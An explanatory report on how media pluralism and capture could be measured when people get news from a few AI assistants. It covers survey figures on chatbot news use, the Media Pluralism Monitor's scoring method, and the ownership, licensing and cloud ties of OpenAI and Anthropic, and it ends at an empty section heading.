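# Measuring pluralism and capture risk when people get information through a few AI assistants

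## What pluralism and capture mean when an assistant answers the question

Media pluralism means that people can get news and opinion from a range of independent sources, so that no single owner, government or viewpoint controls what the public learns. Researchers have measured it for decades, mostly by recording who owns newspapers and broadcasters, how large their audiences are, who pays for them and what political pressure they face. Researchers also study media capture, in which an outlet keeps publishing but serves a government, an owner or some other interest instead of its public.

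An AI assistant is a product that answers questions in its own words, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results). A few companies, called model providers, train and control the underlying language models. In *Who Owns the Answer*, a study for the Media and Journalism Research Center, Dragomir (2026) argues that the established measures of pluralism and capture are still necessary but cover less and less of how people learn about public affairs.

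### From the vote to the reader

Take the question "what did parliament decide yesterday?" and suppose the answer is that parliament voted to raise the retirement age.

When a newspaper reports on a vote, a reporter has chosen it from the day's events and decided whom to phone about it. An editor has chosen the headline and the length, and may have cut a trade union's reply. An owner hired the editor. The reader sees none of this, but the paper has a name, an owner whom people can usually look up, and legal responsibility for what it prints. Pluralism research learned to use these three features.

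With an assistant, people make comparable choices at five points, several of them long before the vote.

Engineers at the provider choose the training data, the text the model learns from. The data predates yesterday's vote, but it supplies background, such as what a pension system is, which parties have fought over it, and which words usually go with "reform". The model learns less of this background for a country whose language makes up only a small share of the text.

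In alignment training, the provider shapes what its model will say, refuse and emphasise, typically by having people or other models rate sample answers against written guidelines. Those ratings partly determine whether the reply mentions the opposition's objection or drops it for brevity.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model and that users usually can't see. The company might instruct the model to keep answers short, to present several sides of a political dispute, or to prefer official sources. It can rewrite these instructions in minutes, without the slow and expensive process of retraining the model.

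Because the vote happened yesterday, the assistant also needs retrieval, which means searching the web or a licensed archive before answering. The company chose which index to search, how to rank the results and which publishers' archives to pay for. Publishers can also block the programs that collect their pages. If the only paper that reported the union's reply blocks them, the reply will probably not reach the user.

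The remaining factor is the interface, which includes whether the user sees a written answer or a list of links, how many sources appear beside it, and which assistant opens by default on a phone. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, says that Google switches AI Overviews off for some news queries, especially on breaking stories, and shows a row of press articles instead. Searches for context on the same events can still produce a summary. Because of Google's choices about when to show summaries, a person who types "what did parliament decide yesterday?" may well get newspaper headlines, while one who types "why is the retirement age going up?" gets an AI answer.

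These decisions may be split among several companies. Dragomir notes that one firm may own the interface, another the model and a third the cloud computers, with media partners licensing the source material. *Generative AI and Democracy* (Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Council of Europe, adds to this list the people who label training data, the testers who probe a model for faults, the managers who set the business model and the users whose conversations become new training material. Dragomir describes the processes involved as "editorial in effect, even if they are not editorial in professional identity".

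The contrast with newspapers is easy to exaggerate, because papers have always relied on news agencies and few readers ever looked up who owned them. A more substantial difference is that a newspaper prints an edition, which anyone can later find in an archive and check. Two people who ask an assistant the same question can get different wording and different sources, and nobody outside the company has a full record of what it told the public on a given day.

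### External pluralism, internal pluralism and capture

External pluralism is diversity across many independent outlets or assistants, each of which may be one-sided. Internal pluralism is diversity of sources and viewpoints within one outlet or assistant. Capture concerns the relationship between an outlet or provider and whomever it serves, so readers cannot identify it from the text alone. An assistant might give lopsided answers about pensions because most of its training text came from one country, even if nobody has captured its provider. A captured newspaper can be fair on 360 days of the year and fail on the five when it covers something its patron cares about.

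These properties don't always occur together, as some hypothetical cases show. Suppose a country has forty newspapers, each with a different owner, and nearly all of them depend on advertising from a single ministry. A count of owners would suggest excellent external pluralism. Yet on the morning after the retirement vote, all forty lead with the minister's version. The equivalent among assistants would be forty apps with different brand names that all run on one provider's model, or several providers that all depend on contracts from the same government.

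Now suppose the country has one public broadcaster and no rival, and the broadcaster gives airtime to every party in parliament, the unions and the employers. The country has no external pluralism but a high degree of internal pluralism. A single assistant that everyone used could work the same way, and on the day of the vote its users might be better informed than the readers of those forty papers. But the arrangement lasts only while the people in charge want it to, and if they change their minds, the audience has no other source to turn to.

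A market can also be concentrated without being captured. Three newspaper groups could have all the readers, for example, without any of them taking orders from anyone. Bouché, Helberger and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as media technology*, observe that a few companies dominate the development of language models, and call this oligopoly a possible but not a necessary sign of reduced pluralism. Drawing on the media scholar Kari Karppinen, they would look at the power relations between the companies, the press and the public before counting how many options a consumer has. That seems right, but the number of companies still matters for capture, because someone who wants to slant the news has fewer of them to influence in a concentrated market.

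European human rights law already treats internal and external pluralism jointly. Bouché and colleagues cite *NIT v Moldova*, a case about a television channel's licence, in which the European Court of Human Rights assessed the channel's own output together with the media system around it. The same reasoning applies fairly naturally to assistants. A partisan assistant with 2% of a country's users adds to the range of views available, but the same product with 80% of them is a serious problem.

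The capture of a model provider by a government or an owner can be confused with what Helberger and colleagues call "infrastructural capture". Their worry is that newsrooms and other democratic institutions may lose their independence if they run on systems that a few technology companies control, even though nobody has bought or threatened them. In that usage, the press is captured rather than the model provider.

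### Why accuracy and competition are different questions

In *Manole v Moldova*, another case that Bouché and colleagues discuss, the Strasbourg court held that states must secure public access to "accurate information and a range of opinion and comment". An assistant's answer can meet one of these demands without meeting the other. The answer "Parliament voted 98 to 87 to raise the retirement age; the minister said this will keep pensions affordable" may be accurate, but it leaves out everyone who objected. Another answer might describe the positions of five parties but get the vote count wrong.

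Users can also notice errors much more easily than omissions. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. No survey could produce a matching figure for omitted viewpoints, because people cannot report an argument they never saw. A provider could therefore eliminate errors without increasing pluralism.

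Economic competition is also a separate issue. A competition authority asks whether firms can raise prices or shut out rivals, and whether customers can switch. Four assistants could compete fiercely on price and speed while all retrieving the same news agency's report of the vote. The case for dispersed media ownership never rested on prices alone. Dragomir credits the legal scholar C. Edwin Baker with arguing that democracy requires dispersed ownership because power over public opinion is political power. Competition helps because a user who distrusts one assistant can try another, but a merger that left every price unchanged could still remove an independent account of what parliament did.

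### How many people get news from assistants

Only a minority of people get news from assistants. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 found that 10% of respondents across its markets use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call it their main source. The weekly share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe, where people already get more of their news through online platforms. Heavy news consumers are more likely than average to use chatbots for news, as are people very far to the political left (16%) or right (15%).

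Other surveys give figures from 9% to about 20%, and much of the spread probably comes from differences in wording and country. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 9% of people across six countries use AI for news, three times the 2024 share. Haner reports that 15% of Americans get news from chatbots "at least sometimes", compared with 9% in 2025, and that 65% never do. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked about the past month and found that roughly one UK adult in five had used AI for news, as 张 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *英调查：约五分之一英国成年人使用AI获取新闻*. For breaking news, only 1% of Americans said they turn first to a chatbot, compared with 36% for a preferred news organisation and 28% for a search engine, in a 2025 Pew poll summarised in Mediaite's *Overhyped?*.

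That last group matters because search engines now write answers too. Simon reports that 57% of respondents saw or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in the previous week. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults come across them at least sometimes, and Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) found that 60% say they ever read them. Few of these people would say that they get news from AI. Counting only deliberate chatbot use therefore understates how many people see an assistant's wording, though nobody knows how many of those summaries concern public affairs.

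How people use chatbots also matters for pluralism. Among those who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, the most common use, and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. The Reuters Institute found that asking about reliability ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. Because people there ask assistants to judge the press, a captured assistant would be unusually valuable to whoever controlled it.

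Chatbot users are much more likely than non-users to trust news from chatbots (44% compared with 17% across the Reuters Institute's markets). Overall, 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. In Simon's survey, 72% of those who used AI for news trusted the answers, which suggests that people trust the answers they get more than they trust chatbots in general. It is unclear whether trust leads people to use chatbots or using them builds trust. The Reuters Institute treats trust as an important part of the decision to use a chatbot, whereas 64% of Simon's respondents gave faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI and only 21% cited more reliable information. Both could be true if people need a minimum of trust to start using chatbots and then continue because they are convenient.

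Users can in principle check an answer by opening its sources. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news, so the 4% represents more than four in ten of those users. Chatbot users are also more likely than users of search or social media to say they click to verify something. These figures are all self-reported, however, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are.

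The evidence from tracked behaviour is bleaker, at least for search summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* tracked the browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025 and collected 68,879 Google searches. Researchers reran each search in April to see whether it produced an AI summary, and 18% did. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

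PPC Land's *google disputes pew study showing ai overviews reduce clicks by half* reports that Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The objection has some merit when applied to the comparison of 8% with 15%. Summaries appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word but on only 8% of one- or two-word searches, and someone who types a question may have less need to click anything than someone who types the name of a website, so the gap may partly reflect different kinds of search. Pew also reran the searches weeks later, so some users saw a different page from the one it analysed. The 1% figure is more reliable because it does not depend on a comparison, and the true rate would have to be at least ten times higher for clicking on a summary's sources to be common. Nearly everyone who sees such a summary therefore gets only its wording from it,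 however good the sources listed beside it.

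## How the Media Pluralism Monitor turns a media system into risk scores

The established measures of pluralism predate AI summaries. The most detailed in Europe is the Media Pluralism Monitor (MPM), which scores the risks to media pluralism in each country every year. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom at the European University Institute produces it with EU co-funding. The centre's overview page, *Media Pluralism Monitor*, lists 31 country reports for the 2026 edition, which came out on 29 June.

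### From the Leuven study to the 2026 edition

The MPM goes back to 2009, when a team led by the University of Leuven in Belgium delivered its *Independent Study on Indicators for Media Pluralism in the Member States* to the European Commission. The team proposed measuring risks to pluralism instead of pluralism itself. There is no agreed number of owners or viewpoints that a country needs, so a direct score would have had no obvious target. Danger signs, such as a minister who owns a television channel, are easier to agree on. The drawback is that a high score shows only that a country's news could easily become one-sided, not that it already is.

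The Leuven prototype had 166 indicators. The centre near Florence has developed the tool since 2014 and run it every year since 2020. The tool now uses 20 indicators, which summarise the answers to about 200 questions. *Monitoring Media Pluralism in the European Union* (Blagojev, Bleyer-Simon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of the 2025 edition. For that edition, the centre modified or added 40 questions, replaced three risk bands with six and changed the formula. It warns in *MPM 2025 results* (2025) that the scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. The rules below come from the 2025 edition, and the 2026 scores are averaged in the same way.

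The indicators fall into four areas of five each:

- Fundamental Protection covers free expression, the safety of journalists, access to information and the independence of regulators.
- Market Plurality covers the concentration and transparency of ownership, the power of digital companies, the finances of the media and commercial pressure on newsrooms.
- Political Independence covers political control of outlets, election coverage, state money and public broadcasters.
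- Social Inclusiveness covers access to media, minorities, local news, gender equality and media literacy.

### Who answers the questions

A team of independent researchers in each country fills in the questionnaire. The legal questions cover whether a safeguard exists, the socio-political questions cover what happens in practice, and the economic questions mostly cover figures such as revenues and audience shares.

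Legal and socio-political questions often come in pairs. In the questionnaire that the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom gives its teams, question 1 is whether the constitution or the laws and courts recognise freedom of expression, and question 5 is whether the country respects it in practice. A country that recognises freedom of expression in its constitution but systematically violates it would get the best score on question 1 and the worst on question 5.

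Some questions require little judgement. On criminal defamation, for example, a country is at low risk if it has abolished the offence, medium risk if the penalty is a fine and high risk if the penalty may be prison. Question 5 requires more judgement, because the team has to decide whether violations are absent, "occasional" or "systematic".

Staff at the centre then check that the team has sourced each answer and that its risk ratings are comparable with those of other countries and years. A national group of experts reviews the most sensitive questions, though the country team decides whether to change its answers. In selected countries, a leading media scholar also reviews all the answers. For Malta, the centre's own staff collected the 2025 data.

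### From answers to a percentage

Every answer becomes a number from 0 (low risk) to 1 (high risk). A yes/no question scores 0 or 1, and a question with three options scores 0, 0.5 or 1. When an answer is a figure, such as a market share, the researchers first use thresholds to sort it into low, medium or high risk.

The centre then combines related questions into sub-indicators. If a sub-indicator has more than one type of question, the centre averages each type separately and then combines the averages, weighting each by the type's own weight multiplied by the square root of the number of questions of that type. If the type weights were equal, four legal questions would together count twice as much as one economic question. In most cases, an indicator is the simple mean of its sub-indicators, an area is the mean of its five indicators, and the overall score is the mean of the four areas.

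The centre changes indicator scores of 0% and 100% to 3% and 97%, to avoid implying that a risk is absent or certain. The six risk bands are very low (0–16%), low (17–33%), medium-low (34–50%), medium-high (51–66%), high (67–83%) and very high (84–100%).

The indicator on ownership concentration, officially called "Plurality of media providers", shows how this works, with one extra step. It uses the Top4 concentration ratio, the combined share of the four largest owners. Country teams look up this share for revenue and audience in television, radio and newspapers, for audience in online news, and for revenue across all media. They also answer legal questions about limits on concentration, including whether the country has a media plurality test, a separate check on how a merger would affect pluralism.

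Suppose a country's media use is 40% television, 15% radio, 10% newspapers and 35% online. The centre multiplies each share by four to get a weight, so sectors with larger audiences count for more. The remaining two sub-indicators each have a weight of 1.

| Sub-indicator | Answers | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television | revenue 1, audience 1 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 1.60 |
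| Radio | revenue 1, audience 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Newspapers | revenue 0.5, audience 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Online news | audience 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| All media together | revenue 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Legal safeguards | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The last column adds up to 4.45 and the weights add up to 6. Dividing 4.45 by 6 gives 0.74, so the country scores 74%, or high risk. With equal weights it would have scored 71%. These weights raise the score because television is both the most concentrated sector and the one people use most.

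One limitation is that further concentration does not change the score once a market share has passed the high-risk threshold. In the example, if the four largest television companies already had 90% of the revenue and bought all their competitors, the country would still score 74%.

A country team may also find that no data exist. The centre can treat this as a risk in itself, because regulators cannot limit concentration that nobody has measured. If a country has audience figures for a sector but no revenue figures, the centre uses the audience figures alone. If it has neither, the centre codes the missing revenue data as very high risk, so a government or company can't improve the country's score by hiding all the numbers.

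### Platforms, hidden owners, politicians and state advertising

The indicator on digital markets covers the online platforms, search engines, aggregators and, since 2025, AI companies that stand between the media and the public. Country teams look up the combined share of the four largest companies (Top4) in online advertising and in the total digital audience, and assess whether publishers get a fair share of the money. In Germany, Google, Meta and Amazon control around 72% of digital advertising, according to the centre's *Germany 2026* (2026). Such figures often rest on estimates and commercial databases, because the companies do not publish transparent accounts for each country.

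To assess ownership transparency, the teams check whether the law requires outlets in every sector to disclose their owners, and whether the public can find out who ultimately benefits. Countries with a free press can still score badly. In 2025, Finland and the Netherlands were at high risk on this indicator, and Spain was at very high risk, as were Hungary and Cyprus.

Political control is harder to establish because a politician may hold an outlet through someone else. Under the 2025 definition, political actors control an outlet if they own more than 10% of its shares or can dominate its shareholders' meeting. The teams are supposed to count shares held through relatives, lawyers and friendly businesspeople. Finding these people takes local knowledge, which is one reason the centre relies on national researchers.

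Governments can also influence outlets they don't own by placing public advertising with friendly ones and withholding it from critics. In 2025 the centre added two questions on this subject, drawing on the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), an EU law that mostly took effect that August. One is about advertising on platforms, and the other is about whether a regulator publishes yearly figures on where the money goes.

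Several questions now mention platforms or AI directly:

- "Do online platforms moderate content with respect to freedom of expression?" (question 11)
- "Is state advertising distributed to online platforms in a fair and transparent manner?"
- Whether the country has "pro-competition initiatives aimed at balancing market power between publishers and online platforms" (question 78)
- Whether there are "financial agreements in your country, between Generative AI providers and media providers" that pay for copyrighted material (question 80)

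None of the four concerns what an assistant tells its users. The instructions for question 11 list Facebook, Instagram, Google, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, but no chatbot. Question 80 addresses AI companies, but only as customers of the press. In 2025, Blagojev and colleagues found that 24 countries had either no negotiations with AI companies or only very limited and problematic ones. Publishers had signed deals mainly in Germany, France and Spain. Those deals covered mainstream media, and their terms were undisclosed. A country's answer to question 80 might improve because two big publishers had signed licences, even if assistants then drew more on those two and less on other publishers.

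### The 2026 results

The EU average in 2026 was 49%, at the top of the medium-low band, according to the Portuguese news agency Lusa's *Portugal* (2026). The 2025 average was also 49%. Sweden had the lowest risk at 26%, followed by Germany at 30%. The European Digital Media Observatory's *Media Pluralism, Media Freedom, and Media Literacy in Bulgaria and Romania* lists Hungary (75%) and Malta (71%) as high-risk outliers.

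The centre's pages *Sweden 2026* (2026), *France 2026* (2026) and *Hungary 2026* (2026) break the totals down by area:

| Country | Overall | Fundamental Protection | Market Plurality | Political Independence | Social Inclusiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 26% | 12% | 55% | 22% | 16% |
| France | 46% | 40% | 71% | 39% | 34% |
| Hungary | 75% | 69% | 85% | 80% | 66% |

Market Plurality is the worst area in all three. Roberta Carlini and Maria Luisa Stasi report on the blog of the Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom that the two highest-risk indicators across the MPM are ownership concentration and digital markets, both at very high risk. The Swedish newspaper Aktuellt i Politiken, in *Mediekoncentration ett problem i alla EU-länder*, reports that every EU member state is at high risk or worse for media ownership concentration.

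Hungary's score reflects several pressures. Fidesz, then the governing party, had nominated every member of the media regulator, and the state distributed its advertising unfairly. In 2025 the Swiss company Ringier sold most of its Hungarian outlets to Indamédia, a company with ties to the government. The score appeared in June 2026 but uses data from 2025, before Fidesz lost power in the April 2026 election, so it describes the media system that the new government inherited. Some problems, such as unfair state advertising, may disappear quickly, but the ownership of private outlets will probably take longer to change.

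### How far to trust the scores

The scores depend heavily on the judgement of a few people in each country. Two careful teams could disagree about whether violations of free expression are occasional, which scores 0.5, or systematic, which scores 1. Averaging reduces the effect of a single disagreement. If an indicator has three sub-indicators with three questions each, changing one answer from 0.5 to 1 adds about 17 points to the sub-indicator, 6 to the indicator, 1 to the area and 0.3 to the overall score. Random errors therefore have little effect on a country's overall score, though they can change the detailed scores a lot.

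A consistently strict or lenient team is a bigger problem, because its errors all go in the same direction. The centre's reviews should catch some of this. Two coders independently rate every "no data" answer, but the centre does not have two teams independently complete the questionnaire for the same country. Doing so would show how much the result depends on who fills it in. Most teams stay the same from year to year, which makes trends within a country more reliable than small gaps between countries. Portugal at 49% and Italy at 51% fall in different bands, but the gap could easily come from a handful of judgements.

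The detailed scores can also look more precise than they are. The Serbian journalists' association NUNS republished the figures for journalists' working conditions in *#MPM2026 report calls on the EU to take binding measures* (2026). Four EU countries scored 97% and Denmark scored 3%, the highest and lowest scores the centre allows. Seven countries, including France and Albania, scored exactly 75%, though it seems unlikely that journalists in those two countries face the same conditions. Two equally weighted questions, one answered "high risk" and the other "medium risk", would produce that score.

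Averaging is a more serious problem, because strengths elsewhere can hide a fatal weakness. The hypothetical country whose forty newspapers all depend on one ministry's advertising could still get a low overall risk score. If state advertising is one of three sub-indicators, moving it from the best score to the worst would raise the country's overall risk score by less than 2 points.

In practice, capture tends to appear in several places at once, which is why Hungary did not receive a medium score. Milder cases are easier to miss. Portugal remained at low risk for Political Independence in 2026 even though the state had completed its takeover of the news agency Lusa and approved a new governance model, which made some of the agency's journalists fear for their independence. Lusa reported this itself. A news agency supplies many other outlets, so a loss of independence there could affect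 far more of the news than the area score indicates.

Single indicators can have the same problem. Serbia's four largest media owners control nearly 80% of the market, according to *MPM 2026* from ANEM, the Serbian broadcasters' association, yet the country's score for ownership concentration is 64%, or medium-high. Its Market Plurality score of 74% is the mean of that figure and four others: 60% for ownership transparency, 67% for media finances, 82% for commercial and owner influence, and 97% for digital markets. A reader who wants to know whether someone could capture a country's media should look at the worst of the detailed scores before the average. The centre publishes these scores, so the problem is mostly how people use the ranking.

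### The case for a European monitor

Countries work less well as the unit of analysis for digital markets, because the 27 research teams are to some extent assessing the same few companies. In 2025 most EU countries scored between 60% and 70% for Market Plurality, and Blagojev and colleagues attribute the similar scores to media and digital markets crossing national borders.

Political influence crosses borders too. The Hungarian government has reportedly acquired much of the Hungarian-language press in neighbouring countries. It also had a financial stake in Euronews, a pan-European channel, although there are no clear signs that it influenced the channel's content. It is hard to know which country's score should include such a risk.

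In *Media pluralism after the EMFA*, Pier Luigi Parcu argues for a second, Europe-wide monitor alongside the national one. He points out that an EU average only combines national conditions, so it cannot show whether a reader in one country can find reliable reporting on EU politics from another, or whether platforms and AI interfaces make serious journalism hard to find. Parcu directs the centre that produces the MPM, so he has an interest in its expansion, but his argument does not depend on who runs the new monitor.

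He would measure such things directly. His list includes access to news across borders, the language barriers that translation or AI tools might lower, and publishers' dependence on a few digital companies. It also includes foreign information manipulation, how well EMFA safeguards work, and whether people who move between countries can follow the news where they live. Part of the legal basis already exists, since Article 26 of the EMFA requires the European Commission to arrange independent yearly monitoring that covers concentration and the effects of online platforms. A European monitor could also address its recommendations to EU institutions, which have more power over a global company than most national governments do.

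The proposal is still a list of subjects, without questions, thresholds or data sources, and Parcu acknowledges that it needs further research. The part about AI interfaces would also require a different kind of evidence. Experts can rate a media law by reading it, but to find out which newspapers an assistant shows to people in Lisbon and in Warsaw, someone would have to ask it questions and record the answers.

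Parcu does not want to replace the national scores, and there are good reasons to keep them. Media laws, public broadcasters and state advertising are still mostly national, and someone who reads the local language is more likely to discover that a newspaper's owner is a friend of the prime minister. National scores also show who should fix a problem. The country reports end with recommendations to particular governments, regulators and publishers, and the European Commission cites the reports in its annual Rule of Law Report. A single European figure would hide the difference between Sweden's 22% and Hungary's 80% for Political Independence, which is largely due to their own governments' actions.

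## Mapping the companies, contracts and data behind an AI answer

Adding assistants to a media monitor would first require deciding what to record about them. Dragomir proposes a list, the Pluralism and Information Control Framework. It combines the traditional data on ownership, funding, audience, editorial conditions and regulation with a second dataset about the systems that produce automated answers. The design draws on consultancy work for European media regulators and on interviews with 16 regulatory experts. The study doesn't quote the interviews, so readers can't tell how far the experts agreed.

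### Five layers and three tiers

The second dataset has five layers:

- Training data covers which publishers' work a model learned from, whether they licensed it, and how much of the text is in each language.
- Models covers whose models run underneath the products people use.
- Compute covers the chips, data centres and cloud services that the models need.
- Interfaces covers the products themselves, from search engines to phone assistants, and how they show their sources.
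- Alignment covers alignment training and the policies that guide it.

Dragomir thinks that training data, interfaces and alignment affect pluralism directly, while compute and models set the conditions for the rest. For example, a company that rents out chips can affect which providers are able to offer answers, and at what price, but it can't use the chips to delete a trade union's reply from an answer about pensions.

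Dragomir's framework has no separate layer for retrieval, which it covers partly under training data and partly under interfaces. This is a weakness, because an assistant trained on very little Latvian text might still give a good answer about Latvian politics if it searches the right newspapers. A regulator using the framework would do well to record retrieval separately.

Dragomir's three tiers sort information by how much of it outsiders can see. The first covers what they can observe now: which interfaces people use, whether answers name their sources, which publishers have licences, which ones block crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), and what happens to publishers' traffic. The second covers what they can partly observe: ownership, partnerships, dependence on particular models and clouds, and purchases by public bodies. The third covers full training datasets, internal alignment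 work and confidential contracts, of which outsiders can see hardly anything.

Dragomir advises regulators to start with what they can observe, because the market would become entrenched while they waited for complete access. Regulators who do this risk measuring what is easy and neglecting what matters. Alignment, for example, directly affects answers, but most of the evidence about it is inside the companies. As a partial remedy, Dragomir suggests asking assistants the same questions repeatedly and looking for patterns across languages, topics and time. This can reveal a slant but not who ordered it.

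The table below applies these ideas to five things that pluralism researchers already record about newspapers and broadcasters.

| Classical indicator | Counterpart for assistants | Data needed | Who holds the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Who can appoint the provider's directors, and who owns the model, cloud and interface if these belong to different companies | Votes attached to each class of share, rights to appoint directors, model licences | Providers, investors, stock-market regulators |
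| Funding | Investors, cloud suppliers, large customers and governments that the provider depends on | Investment terms, minimum-spending contracts, revenue by sales channel, public contracts | Providers, cloud companies, procurement offices |
| Distribution | Which assistants people use for news, and which ones open by default | Usage surveys, contracts for default placement, traffic from assistants to publishers | Survey firms, device makers, publishers |
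| Editorial independence | Who can change the alignment training, the system prompt and the ranking of sources | Written policies, records of changes, repeated tests of answers | Providers, and outside testers for the answers |
| Transparency | What the provider publishes about its sources, contracts and policies | Training-data summaries, categories of licence, ownership filings | Providers, publishers, regulators |

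### What the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement changed

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, amended the contracts between them. Microsoft remained a major shareholder, but the terms Microsoft (2026) announced affect several other parts of the relationship. Someone who checked only the list of shareholders would have missed these changes.

Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products will appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. But OpenAI may now offer all its products through any cloud. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. The announcement does not include the percentage or the cap.

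According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, and in exchange it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the OpenAI products it resells.

Even if Microsoft had sold all its shares the next morning, the announced terms would have let it build products on OpenAI's models until 2032 and collect payments until 2030. The licence is probably the most important of these ties for pluralism, because it lets assistants with different names and owners run on the same model, and someone who looked only at ownership would count those assistants as independent.

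Microsoft also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft would therefore hurt itself if it threatened to cut OpenAI off.

OpenAI also has suppliers other than Microsoft. Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes a 2025 deal under which OpenAI runs services on Google's cloud, and a February 2026 agreement with Amazon. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Google and Amazon make OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, but they are also large technology companies with their own AI products.

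A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, formally controls OpenAI's business, which was reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose). At the end of 2025, the foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A complete entry for OpenAI would therefore include a non-profit that controls it, a shareholder that holds a licence to its models, and several cloud companies that supply it. Such an entry identifies who has the means to apply pressure, but outsiders would need other evidence to find out whether Microsoft, Amazon or anyone else has used them to influence an answer.

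### Who votes in Anthropic, and who supplies it

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a required filing with the US stock-market regulator, describes an unusual division of power in which two of the largest investors have no votes and some of the people with the most votes hold voting shares that give them no financial stake.

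The seven co-founders hold one special share through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares exist. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that a majority of the seven decides how to vote, so any four can control the result. The Long-Term Benefit Trust also holds a single share, which lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. Founder LLC has the deciding vote on the remaining directors.

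Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as the public's shares but normally no vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, gives their stakes and their main commercial ties to the company:

| Holder | Financial stake | Votes | Other ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder LLC | None through its special share | 50.1% on general matters | Its members include Anthropic's chief executive and its president |
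| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board | None listed |
| Public shareholders | In proportion to their shares | At most 49.9% on general matters | None |
| Amazon | 14.6% | None, except where the law requires | At least $110 billion of cloud spending; resells Claude |
| Google | 13.4% | None, except where the law requires | At least $121.3 billion of cloud spending; resells Claude |

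The Media Pluralism Monitor's two tests for political control, a stake above 10% or dominance of the shareholders' meeting, would not work well for Anthropic. A politician who held Amazon's stake would meet the first test without having any votes. One who controlled the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose most of the directors but might meet neither test, because the trust has no say in general votes. For a provider like this, researchers need to record who can appoint the board and who appoints the trustees.

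The arrangement can also change. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains that the founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their share follows the split among public shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date. In October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled, one of them by Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. These rules make a hostile takeover through the stock market very difficult, since even someone who bought every public share would have a minority of the votes. They also mean that anyone trying to gain influence by other means would need to sway only a small number of people.

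Suppliers have a different kind of power. Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a third contract, with Microsoft, worth at least $44.9 billion, and says Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who bought Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, up from 11% in 2023.

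Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warned that cloud providers may put their own computing needs first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. These commercial conflicts don't show that a supplier can edit Claude's answers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Pressure from the cloud companies would thus probably have only an indirect effect, through Anthropic's finances, on people who ask Claude about the news.

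Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, argues that large technology companies invest to hedge their own AI work and avoid controlling stakes only because control would raise red flags. Siegler is guessing at their motives, but a regulator who looked only for controlling shareholders would still overlook these companies.

### Google, xAI and DeepSeek

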